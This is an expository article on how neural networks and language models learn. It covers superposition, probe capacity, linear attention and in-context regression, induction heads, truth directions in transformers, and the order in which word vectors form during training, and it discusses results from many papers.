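The gain in accuracy is too small to support strong conclusions. Each test contains 80 words, so one word changes accuracy by 1.25 percentage points, which is more than the average gain. The decline for French and Spanish is a single word. Over all 18 tests, the improvement is about 13 words out of 1,440. The tests are also not independent, since 15 of the 18 concepts pair English with another language and all 18 use the same split of the word pairs. "Held or improved" also counts ties as successes.

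The increase in the abstraction score is more convincing because it occurred for every concept. If each difference vector is a shared signal plus independent noise, the squared length of the noise is 3.8 times that of the signal at a score of 0.207, and 3.1 times at 0.242. But the attenuation law doesn't directly predict this change, because it compares the two sides of an activation function in an infinitely wide two-layer network, and its proof doesn't cover GELU. In Gemma, the edited MLP adds its output to a vector that 34 earlier layers have built up. It would help to know whether some other change to the same layer, such as deleting the MLP, raises the score as much.

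Yang and colleagues also edited DINOv3, an image transformer, one layer at a time. The abstraction score for shape rose or stayed the same in all 24 layers. The two experiments make it plausible that activations add some context-dependence to concept directions in large models. They don't show that this matters much in practice, since Gemma's probes were already 94% accurate with the activation in place.

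### Storing more features than dimensions

Superposition is the main benefit of nonlinear activations that the linear theory misses. A linear network trained with a square loss depends on the data only through averages and covariances, so it doesn't benefit from features being sparse (rarely active). A feature that is rarely but strongly active has the same effect as one that is usually slightly active if these statistics are the same.

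Suppose two features must pass through a single hidden dimension, and each is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. The lowest expected squared error a linear network can achieve is $p(1-p)$, which it can reach by reproducing one feature and always outputting the mean, $p$, for the other.

A ReLU network can store both features in opposite directions by computing $h=x_1-x_2$ and outputting $[h]_+$ and $[-h]_+$. If only one feature is active, both outputs are correct. If both are active, they cancel and the squared error is 2. The expected error is therefore $2p^2$, which is lower than the linear network's when $p<1/3$. At $p=0.1$, the ReLU network's expected error is 0.02 and the linear network's is 0.09.

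The same thing happened in the experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five features in two dimensions. At an intermediate sparsity, with each feature absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposites and dropped the fifth. When the features were sparser, it arranged all five in a pentagon.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studied the same kind of ReLU model with 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were active at a time. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups: some had vectors of roughly equal length, while the rest had vectors of almost zero length. More features joined the first group as width increased, and beyond a critical width all of them belonged to it. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

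For $E$ active features out of $n$, the critical width grows as

$$m^* \sim E\log\frac nE .$$

With 50 active features out of 10,000, the critical width is about 265, up to a constant factor. A linear network would need 10,000 dimensions to store all the features. Below the critical width, adding dimensions reduces the error slowly, and well above it, the error is inversely proportional to the width. At a width of 1,000, Guo and colleagues' formula gives an average squared error of about 0.0009 per feature, compared with 0.006 for the best linear network. Both the formula and the critical width come from an approximation that treats the stored vectors as nearly random, but the approximation matched trained networks well.

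Their features are independent and, in the main experiments, equally common. When some features are more common than others, the network stores the common ones first, and the critical width increases. Features in language are also strongly correlated, which a linear model can exploit, so the comparison probably exaggerates how badly a linear network would do on text.

### How many features a linear probe can read

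Superposition also raises the question of whether later layers or probes can read the stored features linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that discussions of the linear representation hypothesis often merge. Linear representation, described earlier, means that the internal vector is a sum of scaled feature directions. Linear accessibility means that, for each feature, an inner product with a fixed probe vector recovers the feature's strength to within an error $\epsilon$.

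Suppose that at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once. By a classical result from compressed sensing, order $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough if any decoding method is allowed. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that order $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough and that at least order $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk$ are necessary. For a million features with 100 active, ignoring constants, the bound for general decoding is about 900 dimensions, and the upper and lower bounds for linear probes are about 138,000 and 20,000. With linear probes, the number of features can still grow exponentially with the dimension, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the width needed.

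The square comes from interference between features. If each of the $k$ active features changes a probe's reading by up to $\epsilon/k$, and all the changes have the same sign, the total error can reach $\epsilon$. Random directions in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so keeping the overlap below $\epsilon/k$ requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^2/\epsilon^2$. Keeping it that small for all pairs of features adds the factor $\log m$.

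A linear network that minimizes squared error keeps only as many features as it has dimensions, even though linear probes can read far more features than that from a suitable vector. This is because small errors on every feature add up to a large total. If $m$ features have random directions of length one in $d$ dimensions and $k$ of them are active at strength 1, linear readings have a squared error of about $k/d$ per feature, or $km/d$ in total. An output of zero for every feature has a total error of only $k$. When there are more features than dimensions, the network therefore has a lower error if it drops features than if it crowds them together. A ReLU with a negative bias sets the small errors on inactive features to zero, which makes crowding worthwhile.

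The two 2026 papers also appear to conflict. Garg and colleagues prove that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear probe doesn't significantly increase the number of features it can read. Guo and colleagues' network reads its features with this kind of probe, yet its critical width grows almost in proportion to the number of active features, not to the square of that number. The papers define success differently. Garg and colleagues require a correct reading for every combination of $k$ features, including those whose interference all has the same sign. Guo and colleagues measure the average error over random combinations, in which most of the interference cancels and the total grows only as $\sqrt k$. Which measure is more relevant to a language model depends on how often related features, whose interference may not cancel, are active together.

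## What does attention add?

Attention makes a word's vector depend on the words around it. Even without the softmax, it multiplies token vectors by one another, so its output is not a linear function of the text. Researchers have solved the training of a single attention layer on an artificial regression task, where the layer reduces to a linear network with unusual inputs and can again learn in stages. For data more like text, their proofs cover only the first few gradient steps of very small models.

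### One vector for two meanings

A word-vector model gives "may" the same vector whether it names a month or expresses permission. Karkada and colleagues converted their Wikipedia text to lower case, so capital letters didn't separate the two meanings. Suppose the word means the month one time in ten. Suppose also that the month occurs near "april" 20 times as often as chance, while the verb occurs near it half as often as chance. The ratio for the combined word is then $0.1\times20+0.9\times0.5=2.45$, and the entry for "may" and "april" in $M^\star$ falls from 1.81 to 0.84. The entries for "may" and the other months shrink too, so its vector no longer lies on the circle of months.

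Large models can use context to correct this distortion. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B only the name of a month, the vector for "May" stayed out of place through all the layers. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer, and the vectors for the months came closer to forming a circle. The evidence is a set of plots for one word in one model. The researchers have no theory of how this happens and leave it to future work.

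To correct "May" only in contexts that require it, a model has to let the context and the word interact. A layer that added up the earlier words with fixed weights could not do this. The prompts for the twelve months differ only in the last word, so the layer would shift all twelve vectors equally and leave the circle distorted.

### Linear attention is not linear

An attention head updates the vector $x_t$ of token $t$ by adding

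$$\sum_{s\le t} a_{ts}\,W_Vx_s, \qquad a_{ts} = \frac{\exp\!\big((W_Kx_s)\cdot(W_Qx_t)/\rho\big)}{\sum_{r\le t}\exp\!\big((W_Kx_r)\cdot(W_Qx_t)/\rho\big)},$$

where $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ produce the queries, keys and values, and $\rho$ is a fixed scale. Linear attention drops the exponentials and the division by their sum:

$$a_{ts} = \frac1N\,(W_Kx_s)\cdot(W_Qx_t),$$

where $N$ is the length of the context. The weights $a_{ts}$ can now be negative and need not sum to one, but the output is still cubic in the token vectors, so doubling every $x$ makes the head's contribution eight times as large.

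This nonlinearity is enough to handle "not good", which a linear network cannot do at any depth. As before, let $s=\pm1$ stand for "good" or "bad", and let $c$ be $-1$ for "not" and $+1$ for a neutral word such as "quite". Give the first word the vector $(c,0,1)$ and the adjective the vector $(0,s,0)$. Queries come from the second coordinate, keys from the third and values from the first. The adjective then gives the first word, whose value is $c$, a weight proportional to $s$. It gives itself no weight because its own key is zero. The result is proportional to $sc$, which has the right sign for all four phrases.

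### Regression inside a prompt

In-context learning is the ability to learn a pattern from the prompt without changing the weights. *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studies it with sequences of $N$ example pairs $(x_n, y_n)$ followed by a query $x_q$, whose answer the network must predict. Each $x_n$ has $D$ random coordinates with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, and $y_n = w\cdot x_n$. Each sequence has its own random $w$, so the network must infer $w$ from the examples and cannot store it in its weights.

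Some weights are unnecessary for this task, and if they start at zero, they stay there. The prediction of a linear attention layer is then

$$\hat y_q = \sum_i v_i\,\beta^\top U_i\,x_q, \qquad \beta = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^N y_nx_n .$$

Here $v_i$ is one number from the value matrix of head $i$, and $U_i$ is the part of $W_K^\top W_Q$ that matters. The vector $\beta$ measures how $y$ varies with $x$ in this prompt. With long prompts, the trained layer predicts $\beta^\top\Lambda^{-1}x_q$, which is approximately the least-squares regression prediction.

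For example, take one-dimensional inputs, the pairs $(1,3)$ and $(2,6)$, and the query 4, whose correct answer is 12. Then $\beta=7.5$. If $x^2$ averages 2.5 in the training data, dividing by 2.5 gives the correct slope of 3. A layer trained on prompts this short divides by 5 instead and predicts 6, because two examples usually give an unreliable $\beta$. A layer trained on prompts with 100 examples would predict 11.8 when given 100 examples of the same kind. The layer gets the 2.5 from its training data, not from the prompt, so if the inputs in a long prompt were twice as large as those in training, its slope would be four times too steep.

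### One drop or many

Theorists often treat $W_K^\top W_Q$ as a single matrix, which leaves $v_i$ and $U_i$ as the only weights. Zhang and colleagues show that the layer is then equivalent to a two-layer linear network with one hidden unit per head. Its inputs are the $D^2$ products of an entry of $\beta$ with an entry of $x_q$. These products are cubic in the prompt but contain no weights, so all of the nonlinearity comes before the trainable weights.

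The theory of two-layer networks therefore applies. Since the output is a single number, the correlation between inputs and target has only one mode, so the loss has one long plateau followed by one abrupt drop. When $\Lambda$ is the identity matrix and the initial weights are tiny, the prediction is $\sigma(t)\,\beta^\top x_q$, where $\sigma(t)$ is a logistic curve that rises to $1/(1+\frac{1+D}{N})$. With $D=4$ dimensions and $N=31$ examples, $\sigma(t)$ levels off at 0.86.

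Real transformers keep the key and query matrices separate. In the simplest version, each head has one key vector $k_i$ and one query vector $q_i$, and it contributes $v_i\,(\beta\cdot k_i)(q_i\cdot x_q)$. With at least $D$ heads, this layer can compute everything the merged one can, but it learns differently. Training can stall at $2^D$ different solutions, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of $\Lambda$. When the weights start small, the loss falls in $D$ steps. In each step, another head's key vector aligns with the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue.

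The equations for a single head show why the steps are so far apart. Suppose $v_i$, $k_i$ and $q_i$ all have size $u$ and the two vectors point along an eigenvector with variance $\lambda$. Zhang and colleagues' equations then reduce to

$$\tau\frac{du}{dt} = \lambda^2u^2\left(1-a\lambda u^3\right), \qquad a = 1+\frac{1+\operatorname{Tr}(\Lambda)/\lambda}{N}.$$

Growth from a small initial value $u_0$ takes about $\tau/(\lambda^2u_0)$, so starting ten times smaller makes it take ten times longer. This happens because each weight grows in proportion to the product of two other small weights. In a two-layer network, starting ten times smaller only adds a constant to the growth time.

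Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with four dimensions, four heads and 31 examples per prompt, and the loss at every plateau matched their theory. Their formulas give the losses in this table, and the equation above gives the waiting times, assuming all heads start at the same size.

| Variance along the eigenvector | Loss after the layer learns it | Relative waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 1 |
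| 0.3 | 0.38 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 16 |

(The loss starts at 1. It doesn't reach zero because the layer uses the average covariance from training.)

A layer that stops training after $m$ steps approximately performs principal component regression, which uses only the $m$ directions in which the inputs vary most. As with word2vec, stopping early leaves a simpler version of the final solution. The modes are also as independent here as they were under an aligned start. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) begins from such a start, so training changes only the strengths of features along fixed directions.

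### How far the steps depend on the setup

Merging two matrices removes the steps, so they don't depend on the task alone. Giving each head more than one key and query vector shortens some of the plateaus. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) replaces gradient flow with spectral gradient flow, an idealized version of the Muon optimizer that makes updates equally large in all singular directions. The heads then learn at the same time. Loss reweighting had a similar effect on next-token prediction.

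*Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compared merged and separate matrices and reported similar training dynamics, although separate matrices generalized better when training examples were scarce. This may be compatible with the large difference Zhang and colleagues found, because the steps they observed require small initial weights and are hard to see if the plateaus are short.

Restoring the softmax does not necessarily change the outcome. Zhang and colleagues also saw one drop in the loss with merged matrices and several with separate ones in softmax attention, though they have no proof for this case. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) found that trained softmax heads approximate a form of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and that their output weights sum to zero across heads. A calculation suggests why this helps. When the scores $s_n$ are small,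 a softmax head computes roughly $\bar y + \overline{ys} - \bar y\,\bar s$, where bars denote averages over the prompt. A head with the opposite scores computes roughly $\bar y - \overline{ys} + \bar y\,\bar s$. Subtracting the two removes the unwanted $\bar y$ and leaves, up to a constant factor, the covariance of $y$ and $s$, which is what linear attention computes when the averages are zero.

### Induction heads

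Unlike the random vectors in regression prompts, tokens in text tend to follow particular other tokens. An induction head uses this pattern by finding earlier occurrences of the current token and raising the scores of the tokens that came next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described such heads in 2021, and a year later Catherine Olsson and colleagues observed that language models of various sizes acquire them around the time of an abrupt drop in the loss.

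*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2024) reproduced this with Markov chains, random sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. Each sequence had newly drawn transition probabilities and usually two or three possible tokens. For the sequence "a b a b a a b a b a", a unigram strategy counts tokens and gives "b" a 40% probability of coming next. Because the sequence ends in "a", a bigram strategy looks only at what followed each earlier "a", which was "b" four times out of five. If the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the best estimate adds one to each count, which gives $(4+1)/(5+2)$, or 71%.

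A two-layer transformer without MLPs can compute the bigram estimate. In the first layer, each position copies the token before it. In the second, the current token attends to every position whose copied token matches it, and adds up the tokens there. When Edelman and colleagues trained such a transformer, it began with uniform predictions, quickly moved close to the unigram strategy, stayed there for a long time, and then abruptly switched to bigrams, which a one-layer transformer never did. The two-layer transformer's final attention patterns matched the construction described above.

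To explain the order, they reduced the transformer to a model with no softmax. If the rows of $E$ are the one-hot tokens, the model computes

$$f(E) = \operatorname{mask}\!\left(E\,W\,(ME)^\top\right)E,$$

where the mask hides later tokens. The matrix $M$ contains one weight $v_j$ for looking back $j-1$ tokens and plays the part of the first layer, while $W$ decides which tokens match and plays the part of the second. With $v_2=1$, all other $v_j=0$ and $W=I$, the model counts bigrams. With only $v_1=1$ and every entry of $W$ equal to 1, it counts unigrams.

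If all weights start equal, the first gradient step pushes $W$ towards the identity. For two tokens, its diagonal entries gain about four times as much as the others. The gradient on $v$ mostly favours $v_1$, which is useless for bigrams. If the change in $W$ is small, the result is close to the unigram solution. The next step makes $v_2$ the largest weight in the first layer, but only after the second layer, $W$, has started to match tokens.

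The calculation also predicts that the model should start attending to the tokens three and five positions back, as well as the previous one. In a Markov chain with a two-token vocabulary, the correlation between positions $j$ apart is $\lambda^j$, where $\lambda$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and is as often positive as negative. The benefit of attending $j$ tokens back is then roughly the average of $\lambda^{j+1}$ over all chains. It vanishes when $j$ is even, and for $j=3$ it is 40% of its value for $j=1$. Edelman and colleagues saw this alternation between odd and even distances in the full transformer shortly before its second drop in loss, which suggests that the two models learn in a similar way.

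The minimal model passes through the unigram phase quickly or skips it, while the transformer plateaus there for a length of time that nobody has derived. The proof that the minimal model reaches the bigram solution covers only two gradient steps, uses a different loss and switches to specially chosen chains for the second step, and there is no equivalent of the logistic curve.

The plateaus also differ from those in word2vec and in-context regression, where every mode the model has learned remains part of the final solution. Here, the model has to unlearn unigram counting, which isn't part of the bigram solution. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers learn bigrams much faster when trained on chains in which unigrams carry no information, even if they are tested on ordinary chains. Learning a simple solution first can therefore slow the learning of a better one.

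Transformers with three heads per layer also learned trigrams, after going through unigram and bigram stages. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that the original study assumed unlimited data and did not test what happens when the distribution of chains changes.

### Weight matrices as memories

Predicting real text requires both facts about the whole corpus and patterns in the prompt. *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) combined the two. All its sequences came from the same Markov chain, except that certain trigger tokens were each followed by a token that stayed the same within a sequence but varied between sequences. Similarly, "Mr" might always be followed by "Bennet" in one novel and by "Pickwick" in another. The model has to store the chain in its weights and use an induction head to predict what follows the triggers. Edelman and colleagues credit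 the paper with finding distinct stages of training and with showing that a few gradient steps, from the top layer down, are enough to produce a solution.

Bietti and colleagues described weight matrices as associative memories. If $e_x$ is the input vector of token $x$, and $u_{g(x)}$ is the output vector of the token it should bring to mind, a matrix can store all the pairs as a sum:

$$W = \sum_x u_{g(x)}\,e_x^\top .$$

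If the input vectors are orthonormal, then $We_x = u_{g(x)}$, because every other term vanishes. Training with cross-entropy forms such a memory almost immediately. At the start, the model assigns every token the same probability, so the first gradient step adds $(u_{g(x)} - \bar{u})e_x^\top$ for each $x$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average output vector. If the tokens are equally frequent, one large step can store every pair.

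Keys and queries take longer to learn because their gradients near zero contain products of other small weights, so memories usually form before attention becomes selective. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) proves that, in its model, keys and queries stay at their initial scale throughout the first stage of training, while other weights align with a single direction. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) also finds that they stay small at first and later collapse to low rank. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) shows that, in a task with a frequent but misleading continuation, a feed-forward matrix learns this continuation first and the value matrix learns to copy tokens next, while attention is still nearly uniform.

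### A direction for truth

Linear probes on a language model's internal vectors can often separate true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a one-layer transformer that develops a direction separating true from false, starting from an associative memory. Their training examples have the form $x\;y\;x'\;y'$, where $x$ and $x'$ are subjects ("the capital of France") and $y$ and $y'$ are attributes ("Paris"). With probability $\rho$, both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. The model should therefore be less confident about $y'$ when $y$ is wrong. Tracking whether $y$ is correct helps most at $\rho=0.5$, where it reduces the loss on $y'$ by up to one bit.

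The theory assumes that falsehoods cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on 71,274 labelled events from news articles, about 2% of which counted as false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But the labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a minister did not resign contains a "false" event. The test therefore shows that denials cluster, but not that false statements do.

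In the simplest model, the token vectors are fixed, attention is uniform, and training changes only the value matrix $W$. With 20 subjects and $\rho=0.8$, the matrix first learned to map each subject to its correct attribute. It then learned to subtract the vectors of the subject and attribute it had read. Last, it learned to map each attribute back to its subject. Leaving out position and writing $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\beta_1,\beta_2$ for positive strengths, the sum of what it adds for $x$ and $y$ is

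$$W(e_x+e_y) = -\alpha_1e_x+\alpha_2e_{g^{-1}(y)}+\beta_1u_{g(x)}-\beta_2u_y .$$

If $y$ is correct, then $y=g(x)$, and the terms cancel in pairs. Otherwise all four remain, so a false statement produces a longer vector than a true one.

No linear probe can detect this difference in length directly, for the same reason that no linear network can handle "not good". Swapping the correct attributes of two subjects turns two true statements into two false ones, but before normalization, the vectors of the true pair and the false pair have the same sum.

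Normalization, which rescales each vector to a fixed length, supplies the nonlinearity that makes true and false statements linearly separable. If all four strengths are 1, the vector at $y$ has a squared length of 2 after a true statement and 3 after a false one. One coordinate marks the position and is always 1 before normalization. Dividing by the length changes it to 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, so a probe that reads this coordinate separates them perfectly. The same rescaling makes the model's prediction of $y'$ more confident in a true context. Attention in this model only brings $x$ and $y$ together.

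Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three gradient steps can produce most of this structure when the researchers choose which part of the loss each step uses. They also trained a one-layer model in full, with 512 subjects and $\rho=0.99$. It memorized the attributes within 1,000 batches, but the truth direction appeared abruptly only after about 7,500. As in the simpler model, probes worked only after normalization. The direction took longer to appear at $\rho=0.999$ and never appeared when every statement was true. Small transformers with MLPs and up to nine layers went through the same two phases on simple English sentences. Each of these models learned a single relation, such as where people work.

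### How far pretrained models agree

The behaviour of Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, fits the theory. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones. When Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the model's internal vectors in the direction from the average for false sentences to the average for true ones, the correct answer usually became more likely, even after misleading context. This direction therefore affects the model's predictions, but the experiment doesn't show how the model computes it.

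For the course of training, they used saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The table shows how often it completed a fact correctly and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding sentences were true. (A probe score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
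| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.65 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.75 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see something like the two phases, because the model's uncertainty after false context kept growing when memorization had nearly levelled off. The probe scores support this less. By step 5,000, the model had memorized half as many facts as it eventually would, and the probe's score had risen nearly halfway from chance to its final value, so the two rose almost together. The researchers suggest that real models are continually trained on new facts, which would blur the phases.

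They found no evidence that normalization also creates the truth direction in Pythia, where the direction builds up gradually over many layers. In their theory, "true" means only that a statement gives the attribute that most often follows its subject in the training data, so a widespread misconception would count as true.

### Why several layers are harder

The solution for in-context regression works because the products of $\beta$ and $x_q$ depend only on the prompt. A second attention layer's inputs would change as the first layer learned, so no fixed table of statistics would determine what the second layer learns the way $M^\star$ does for word2vec. Edelman and colleagues' minimal model has this problem with two layers, which is one reason their proof stops after two steps. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, each with an MLP as well as attention.

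The data are also much simpler than text. Gaussian vectors have no grammar, two-token Markov chains have no topics, and Ravfogel and colleagues' synthetic facts all involve a single relation, with no logical connections between them. None of these models explains how a network could learn from co-occurrence that "May" has two meanings and then use context to choose between them.

Karkada and colleagues suggest one way to connect learning within a prompt to learning during training. Other researchers had given language models prompts in which words followed a random walk on a hidden grid, and found that the models' internal vectors for the words became arranged like the grid. Karkada and colleagues calculated the embeddings of a grid from co-occurrence that falls off with distance. These embeddings reproduced the centre of the grid accurately but distorted its edges, as the language models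 had. They hypothesize that transformers compute co-occurrence statistics within the prompt and do something similar to factorizing them. If so, the theory of word vectors might describe learning within a prompt as well as during training, but nobody has yet identified the attention heads that would perform this computation.

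## Do large language models bear the linear theory out?

Large language models support the linear theory's broad claim that networks learn simple, widespread patterns before finer ones. In saved checkpoints of real models, word vectors acquire much of their recognizable structure within the first 15% of training, and some of it within the first 1%. But the researchers studying these checkpoints didn't measure modes, so their results can't confirm the theory's formula for when each mode appears. Standard training also differs from gradient flow in ways that could change the order of learning.

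### Pairs before larger groups

A pattern can be "simple" in two senses. In the theory of word2vec, every pattern comes from one table of word pairs, and training learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. Another line of research ranks patterns by how many words they involve. The frequency of a single word is a first-order statistic, the frequency of a pair is second-order, and so on. A model that factorizes a table of pairs can't learn statistics above second order, so its theory doesn't cover later stages. But if large networks also learn pair statistics first, the theory could describe an early part of their training.

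*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found this order in image classifiers, which relied first on means and covariances and only later on higher-order statistics. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to text by proving that the frequencies of short token sequences correspond to means and covariances. With one-hot coding, the mean of the entry for word $i$ is how often $i$ occurs. The mean product of the entry for $i$ at one position and the entry for $j$ at the next is how often $j$ follows $i$.

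Belrose and colleagues then generated random text that matched only the single-token or pair frequencies of the Pile, the text Pythia was trained on. Over the course of training, Pythia's loss on this random text fell, then rose, then fell below its earlier minimum. The first fall is what one would expect from a model learning these frequencies. The rise probably came from the model using patterns in how words fit together that the random text lacks. Belrose and colleagues attribute the final fall to in-context learning. A linear next-token predictor would show a similar rise on the single-token text once it had learned pair frequencies, but its loss on the pair text would only fall.

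Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) tested higher orders in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*. They made "clones" of a Wikipedia dataset that preserve only interactions among at most a chosen number of tokens. They trained an ordinary transformer with four attention blocks to fill in hidden words in the real text, and measured its loss on the clones. The losses were close for about 20 passes through the data. After about 60, the loss had stopped improving on the low-order clones but was still falling on the high-order ones.

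They also explained the order in a simplified transformer, whose attention weights don't depend on the tokens and whose only activation function is squaring. With two layers and one number $x_j$ per token, the prediction for the hidden token is

$$\hat y = \sum_j a_jx_j + \sum_j a_j\Big(\sum_k B_{jk}x_k\Big)^2 .$$

The first sum is a linear model, and the second captures larger groups of tokens by multiplying their numbers together. When all the weights are near zero, the gradient on $a$ is not small, but the gradient on $B$ is, because it is proportional to entries of both $a$ and $B$. The linear part therefore trains first. On artificial data in which four tokens interact at a time, a three-layer version stalled at the best approximation based on pairs, then at the best one based on triples. This is the closest link between the two meanings of "simple", because here a nonlinear network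 begins as a linear one. However, the derivation covers a much simpler form of attention than language models use.

Other work orders patterns by how much data a model needs to learn them. According to Rende and colleagues, research including *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (2024) found that transformers learn longer-range correlations in an artificial grammar as the training set grows. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) supports its main thesis with the low-order-first principle and describes a perceptron, a very simple classifier, that uses means and variances before anything more complicated.

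### Patterns that act as units

A more recent experiment examines what happens after a model has learned a small pattern. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, invented a language with five classes of token: A, B, M, N and filler. M tokens accompany the pattern BAA, and N tokens accompany ABA. Both patterns contain two A's and one B, so counting which tokens occur together isn't enough to determine which pattern M belongs to.

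They trained small transformers to fill in hidden tokens. In one with eight layers, the vectors for A and B had separated by step 4,000, but those for M and N didn't separate until about step 39,200. In a control language, where every BAA became ABA, M and N were still mixed after as many as 1.5 million steps. (Counts do contain one other clue, since M never shares a sequence with another M but sometimes shares one with N. The control language contains the same clue, so it can't explain the difference.)

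Wang and colleagues conclude that learning in language models is "not merely the accumulation of token co-occurrence statistics". This is a real limit for models such as word2vec, which ignore the token order that distinguishes BAA from ABA. The experiment is weaker evidence for a general preference for simple patterns. A model can't associate M with BAA before it can distinguish BAA from ABA, so the order of learning was partly inevitable. The two stages also overlapped. In tests on 100 trained models, the models began learning the second kind of pattern as soon as they detected the first.

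### Word vectors during training

Two studies followed the word vectors themselves. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, used 153 checkpoints of Pythia-12B and 186 of OLMo-7B, another open model. At each checkpoint they calculated the distances between word vectors and correlated these distances with outside information, such as human ratings of similarity or whether two words share a part of speech. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, examined the unembedding vectors, which they call the readout, and tested whether a linear probe could sort them into 35 WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals.

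| What the researchers tracked | Model | When it changed |
|---|---|---|
| WordNet categories in the readout | Pythia-160M | Largest gains at steps 128–1,000 for 33 of 35 |
| Overall reorganization of the readout | Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B | Fastest at steps 512–1,600 |
| Agreement with human similarity ratings | Pythia-12B | Near its final value within 10,000 steps |
| Part of speech and verb classes | Pythia-12B | Peak at about 20,000 steps |
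| Grouping of words by frequency rank | Pythia-12B | Rises throughout training |
| Rare nouns moving closer to their plurals | Pythia-12B | After step 20,000 |

(Training lasts about 143,000 steps.)

The linear theory predicts roughly this order. Categories with many words appear early, and the largest late changes involve pairs of rare words. An eigenvalue grows with the number of words that share a pattern, so a pattern shared by only two words, such as a technical noun and its plural, has a smaller eigenvalue.

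Word frequency is a competing explanation. An input embedding receives a gradient only when its word appears in the current batch, so the embeddings of rare words are updated less often. Papadimitriou and Prince found that common words reached their final arrangement sooner, although each appearance moved them less, and they acknowledge that their method can't separate frequency from other causes. QWEM avoids this problem because its weights are chosen to count all pairs equally, which ordinary training doesn't do.

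In Pythia, the correlation with part of speech peaked and then declined. This is consistent with a theory in which modes never shrink, because a mode can keep its full strength while later modes add to the distances between words and so reduce its share of them. The same dilution makes the signal-to-noise ratio of word analogies rise and then fall. In OLMo, by contrast, the correlation rose sharply at first and then kept rising.

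Neither study tests the theory's prediction that models learn broad categories before the narrower ones inside them. The 35 WordNet categories are all broad. Testing the prediction would require measuring when a model separates animals from plants and when it separates birds from fish.

### Hidden states ahead of outputs

He and colleagues also found that a model can encode information before its outputs reflect it. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should rank "are" above "is". By step 512 of training, a linear probe on the final hidden states of Pythia-6.9B could classify the subjects of such phrases as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's choice of verb was still at chance. A probe on the prompt's tokens alone did little better than chance, so the probe on the hidden states must have used information that attention had carried forward from an earlier word.

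To test whether the readout was responsible, they combined hidden states from one checkpoint with the readout from another. In Pythia-1B, using the step-1,000 readout reduced next-token loss by 1.50 nats (units of natural logarithm) for step-256 hidden states and by 0.15 nats for step-512 hidden states. The readout therefore lagged behind the hidden states early in training.

Yang and colleagues' work on concept directions assumes that the readout is always optimal for the current hidden states. This assumption fails for Pythia at the start of training. It becomes reasonable later, when the hidden states at each checkpoint work best with the readout from that checkpoint or a neighbouring one. Yang and colleagues' predictions for early training, including the temporary overshoot in the abstraction score, are therefore the least likely to hold in a language model.

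The lag also complicates the evidence that low-order statistics are learned first. Belrose and colleagues measured the loss, which depends on the readout. If hidden states encode whether a distant noun is singular or plural by step 512, a model whose predictions resemble word frequencies may already encode much more than that. The order in which outputs improve partly reflects the order in which the readout learns to use what the hidden states encode.

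He et al. found a similar window of rapid change in OLMo-2-7B, 1–3% of the way through its main training phase, but it didn't stand out clearly from chance ($p=0.12$). Their account of how individual readout directions appear and decay depends on the choice of checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of these directions appeared early and then decayed, but the figure dropped to 0.02% when the analysis began at step 256.

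### Parts of speech or topics first?

Word2vec's strongest modes on Wikipedia are topics, such as biography and government. Yet *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* (Saphra and Lopez, 2018) found that a language model learned parts of speech before topics. The model was a two-layer LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one word at a time and updates an internal memory. Saphra and Lopez trained it on 227 million tokens of Wikipedia and compared its hidden states with those of networks trained to predict labels for the next word. Among these networks, the LSTM's recurrent layers most resembled the one that predicted parts of speech. They least resembled the one that predicted topics, and that resemblance took the longest to settle.

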